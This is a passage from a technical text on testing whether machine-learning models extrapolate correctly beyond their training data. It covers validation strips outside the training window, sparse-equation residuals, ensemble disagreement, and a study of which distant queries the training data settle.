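Adding training points in an empty region tests coverage more directly. If a few points lower the error across the whole region, the class was suitable and only lacked data in that direction. If the error falls only near the new points, the class is too broad for the features, and each new region will need its own data. If the model can't fit even the new points, more data won't help.

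The comparison needs a control that adds the same number of points in places the data already cover. In the two-block price table, one price from an empty block determines every remaining price, while measuring a known price again adds nothing. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) uses a strict version of this control to evaluate uncertainty estimates. It divides the inputs into shells and compares two training sets of equal size, one spread over all the shells and the other omitting the outermost. With the second set, about a fifth of the test points have no training data nearby. A good estimate of uncertainty about the function should rise there, but an estimate of the noise in the outputs should stay the same.

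### A strip just outside the window

A developer often has a short list of candidate models and wants to know which will extrapolate. Aguilar and colleagues propose fitting each model on the window and choosing the one with the lowest error on a narrow strip just beyond it.

Their rule for the width compares two candidates whose root-mean-square gap inside the window is at most ε. Suppose that at a distance u past the edge, the candidates differ by at least ru. Over a strip of width δ, the average of (ru)² is r²δ²/3, so the root-mean-square gap in the strip is at least rδ/√3. This is at least ε if

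δ ≥ √3 · ε / r

The rule doesn't take account of noise or the number of examples. With n_V examples in the strip and noise σ, the best test between two known functions is correct with probability

Φ(t_V/2), where t_V = √n_V · (gap in the strip) / σ

This is the expression that Proposition 1 gives for the window, except that there it is only a ceiling.

A strip can separate the sine from the function that follows its tangent after π, although the two are identical inside the window. With 100 examples from a strip of width 1 and noise of 0.1, t_V is about 6 and the best test is right 99.9 per cent of the time. With a strip half as wide, it is right only 65 per cent of the time, because the gap between the two functions at first grows as the cube of the distance past π and is still tiny within the narrower strip.

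In the main experiment, the target was sin x with a little noise. The training window ran from −π to 0 with 200 examples, and the strip ran from 0 to π with 100. The four candidates were least-squares fits on Fourier features, on powers of x up to the seventh, on powers up to the ninth, and on x alone. Selection on the strip chose the Fourier features all 300 times. Five-fold cross-validation inside the window chose them 244 times (81.3 per cent) and chose one of the two larger polynomials the other 56 times. Those polynomials fit the window almost as well as the Fourier features do, so noise can change which candidate cross-validation chooses.

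The comparison favours the strip, which was as wide as the training window and supplied 100 labelled examples that cross-validation never used. Aguilar and colleagues therefore also tried narrower strips. For the seventh-degree polynomial, the width rule gave a minimum of 0.017. These are the shares of correct selections at the same noise level:

| Strip width | Share of the window's width | 25 examples | 100 examples |
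|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6% | 68% | 66% |
| 0.08 | 2.5% | 69% | 78% |
| 0.16 | 5% | 82% | 90% |
| 0.32 | 10% | 94% | 97% |
| 0.64 | 20% | 99% | 99% |

Near the minimum width, the strip unsurprisingly did worse than cross-validation, because the rule makes the gap in the strip only as large as the gap in the window, and the strip has fewer examples. Across 144 combinations of width, sample size and noise, the strip beat cross-validation in all 71 cases with t_V of at least 6, and in only 4 of the other 73. The best test between two known functions would need a t_V of only about 1.8 to match cross-validation, but here the rule had to choose among four fitted models.

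The method needs data from beyond the window, because any score computed inside the window is subject to the ceiling in Proposition 1. If no such data exist, a developer can shrink the training window and use the excluded outer edge as the strip. This tests extrapolation from the middle of the data to the edge, and it assumes that the candidate that extrapolates well to the edge will also extrapolate well beyond it.

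A strip also doesn't show differences that begin farther out. For example, the GELU network that followed the parabola best just outside its training range eventually failed. If every candidate on the list is wrong, choosing by the strip still selects a wrong one.

### The residual of a sparse equation

Another test from Aguilar and colleagues expresses the data in each candidate set of coordinates and uses SINDy to fit a polynomial formula with few terms on the window. It then measures the formula's squared error outside the window, relative to the variation in the target. In the right coordinates, a short formula should continue to hold outside the window.

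The main trial had eight functions and 35 pairings of a function with a set of coordinates. For most pairings, the formula described the function's rate of change. These are some of the results for sin x:

| Coordinates | Residual inside the window | Residual outside |
|---|---|---|
| sin x, cos x | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| x | 0.0006 | 0.97 |
| sin 2x, cos 2x | 0.0000 | 3.62 |
| Powers of x up to the third | 0.0000 | 11.61 |

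The residual completely separated the correct pairings from the wrong ones. It was below 0.00005 for all 12 pairings whose coordinates were labelled correct and above 0.09 for all 23 labelled wrong. Over all 35 pairings, its rank correlation with the label marking coordinates as wrong was 0.82, the highest value possible for a yes-or-no label with this split.

The labels are less certain. One pairing labelled "wrong" describes sin 2x using sin x and cos x. The rate of change of sin 2x is 2(cos²x − sin²x), which a second-degree polynomial in those coordinates can express exactly. The residual of 0.096 therefore came from a fit that missed the right formula, not from the coordinates.

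The margin was much smaller on real data. For the planets, the residual was 0.012 with the orbit's size and the star's mass, and 0.037 when the star's temperature replaced its mass. The difference was probably small because heavier stars tend to be hotter.

Like the strip, the residual requires outputs from outside the window, and someone who has them could measure each model's OOD error directly. The residual also helps distinguish errors caused by the features from errors caused by the model's class or training. A sparse formula in the logarithms of orbit size and mass extrapolated well, but the neural network with the same features did not, so the network's class or training was at fault.

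The test can't rank the coordinates when no candidate formula fits. For tanh(5 sin x cos 2x), the residuals outside the window were 0.19 and 0.52 for two sets of Fourier features and 1.00 for raw x and its powers. None of the polynomial formulas could express the function, so a high residual did not mean that the coordinates were wrong. The residuals inside the window help a little, since they were also 0.19 and 0.52 for the Fourier features. We would expect this match if the features fold the test inputs correctly but the class leaves out the target, as with the missing harmonic.

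### Models that fit the data and disagree

One can check for missing coverage without labels from the test region by searching for two functions in the class that fit the training data but differ at a test input. For a linear head, the weighted-sum rule gives an exact answer. For networks, the usual substitute is an ensemble of models trained from different random starting points.

If two models from the same class fit noise-free data exactly but disagree on a test input, the data do not determine the answer there within that class. Agreement across an ensemble is much weaker evidence that the data do determine it, because training may lead every model to the same wrong function. In the multiplication task without the cell (1, 1), models whose product weights start at different values disagree at (2, 2), but models whose product weights all start at 0 agree on a wrong answer. A more thorough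 way to look for disagreement is to fit a second model to the same data while pushing its prediction at the test input away from the first model's.

All the functions in the class that fit the data can agree on an answer that is wrong, because the class may not include the target function. The additive model in the same task fails this way.

Rocha and colleagues measured how closely ensemble members agree when they are wrong, using the target 1/r², where r is the distance from the centre. At distances beyond the training data, an ordinary ReLU ensemble had an error of 2.42, but the disagreement among its members was only 9 per cent as large. The members all extrapolated in straight lines in much the same direction. Another ensemble received only r, so its predictions could not depend on the angle. Its error was only 0.046 at new angles, but 4.88 at new distances, worse than the ordinary ensemble's.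 Testing new angles and new distances separately showed that the built-in symmetry worked but the learned dependence on distance did not.

### Distant queries that the data settle

In the chirp study, Rocha and colleagues tested whether such warning signs can separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The target was sin(x² + y²). The 1,200 training points came from a quarter-ring between radii 1 and 2.2, and the distant queries from radii between 2.2 and 4. A search over formulas recovered the exact expression from the raw coordinates.

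Rocha and colleagues used that expression to determine that the target depends only on u = x² + y² and repeats every 2π in u. The training data cover u from 1 to 4.84, and the queries run from 4.84 to 16. Shifting the training range by one and two periods covers the parts of the query range from 7.28 to 11.12 and from 13.57 to 16. Together these make up 56.2 per cent of the query range, and 56.3 per cent of the sampled queries fell in them.

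| | Settled by the data (56.3%) | Not settled (43.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the nearest training point | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| Disagreement among six networks | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Error of the networks | 4.43 | 4.21 |

The networks were about equally wrong on the queries that the training data settle and on those they don't, even though the target stays between −1 and 1. Their disagreement with each other was less than a quarter of their error. Distance from the training data and disagreement both ranked the queries backwards. The closest band of queries, with u between 4.84 and 7.28, is unsettled, and the settled bands are farther out. On the settled queries, the recovered formula was correct to within rounding error.

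This is consistent with the density check for materials, which measured closeness in representation space, whereas the chirp study measured distances between raw inputs. If u were represented as a point on a circle with period 2π, every settled query would fall within the range of the training data.

The figure of 56.3 per cent also depends on how much one assumes, which here is only the period and the dependence on u. Someone who trusted the whole formula could answer every query, while someone who assumed only a smooth function of x and y could answer hardly any.

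The search could recover the formula because the sine was among its available operations. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine, the search returned a wrong formula without any warning. On a score that balances fit against the number of parameters, this formula still beat the runner-up by more than twice the margin they required, so a clear winner did not show that the class was correct. The failure was visible in the training error, which was about 0.02, compared with 10⁻³² for the true formula. This check worked so well because the data had no noise. With noisy measurements, a wrong formula can pass the check if it fits the training data to within the noise.
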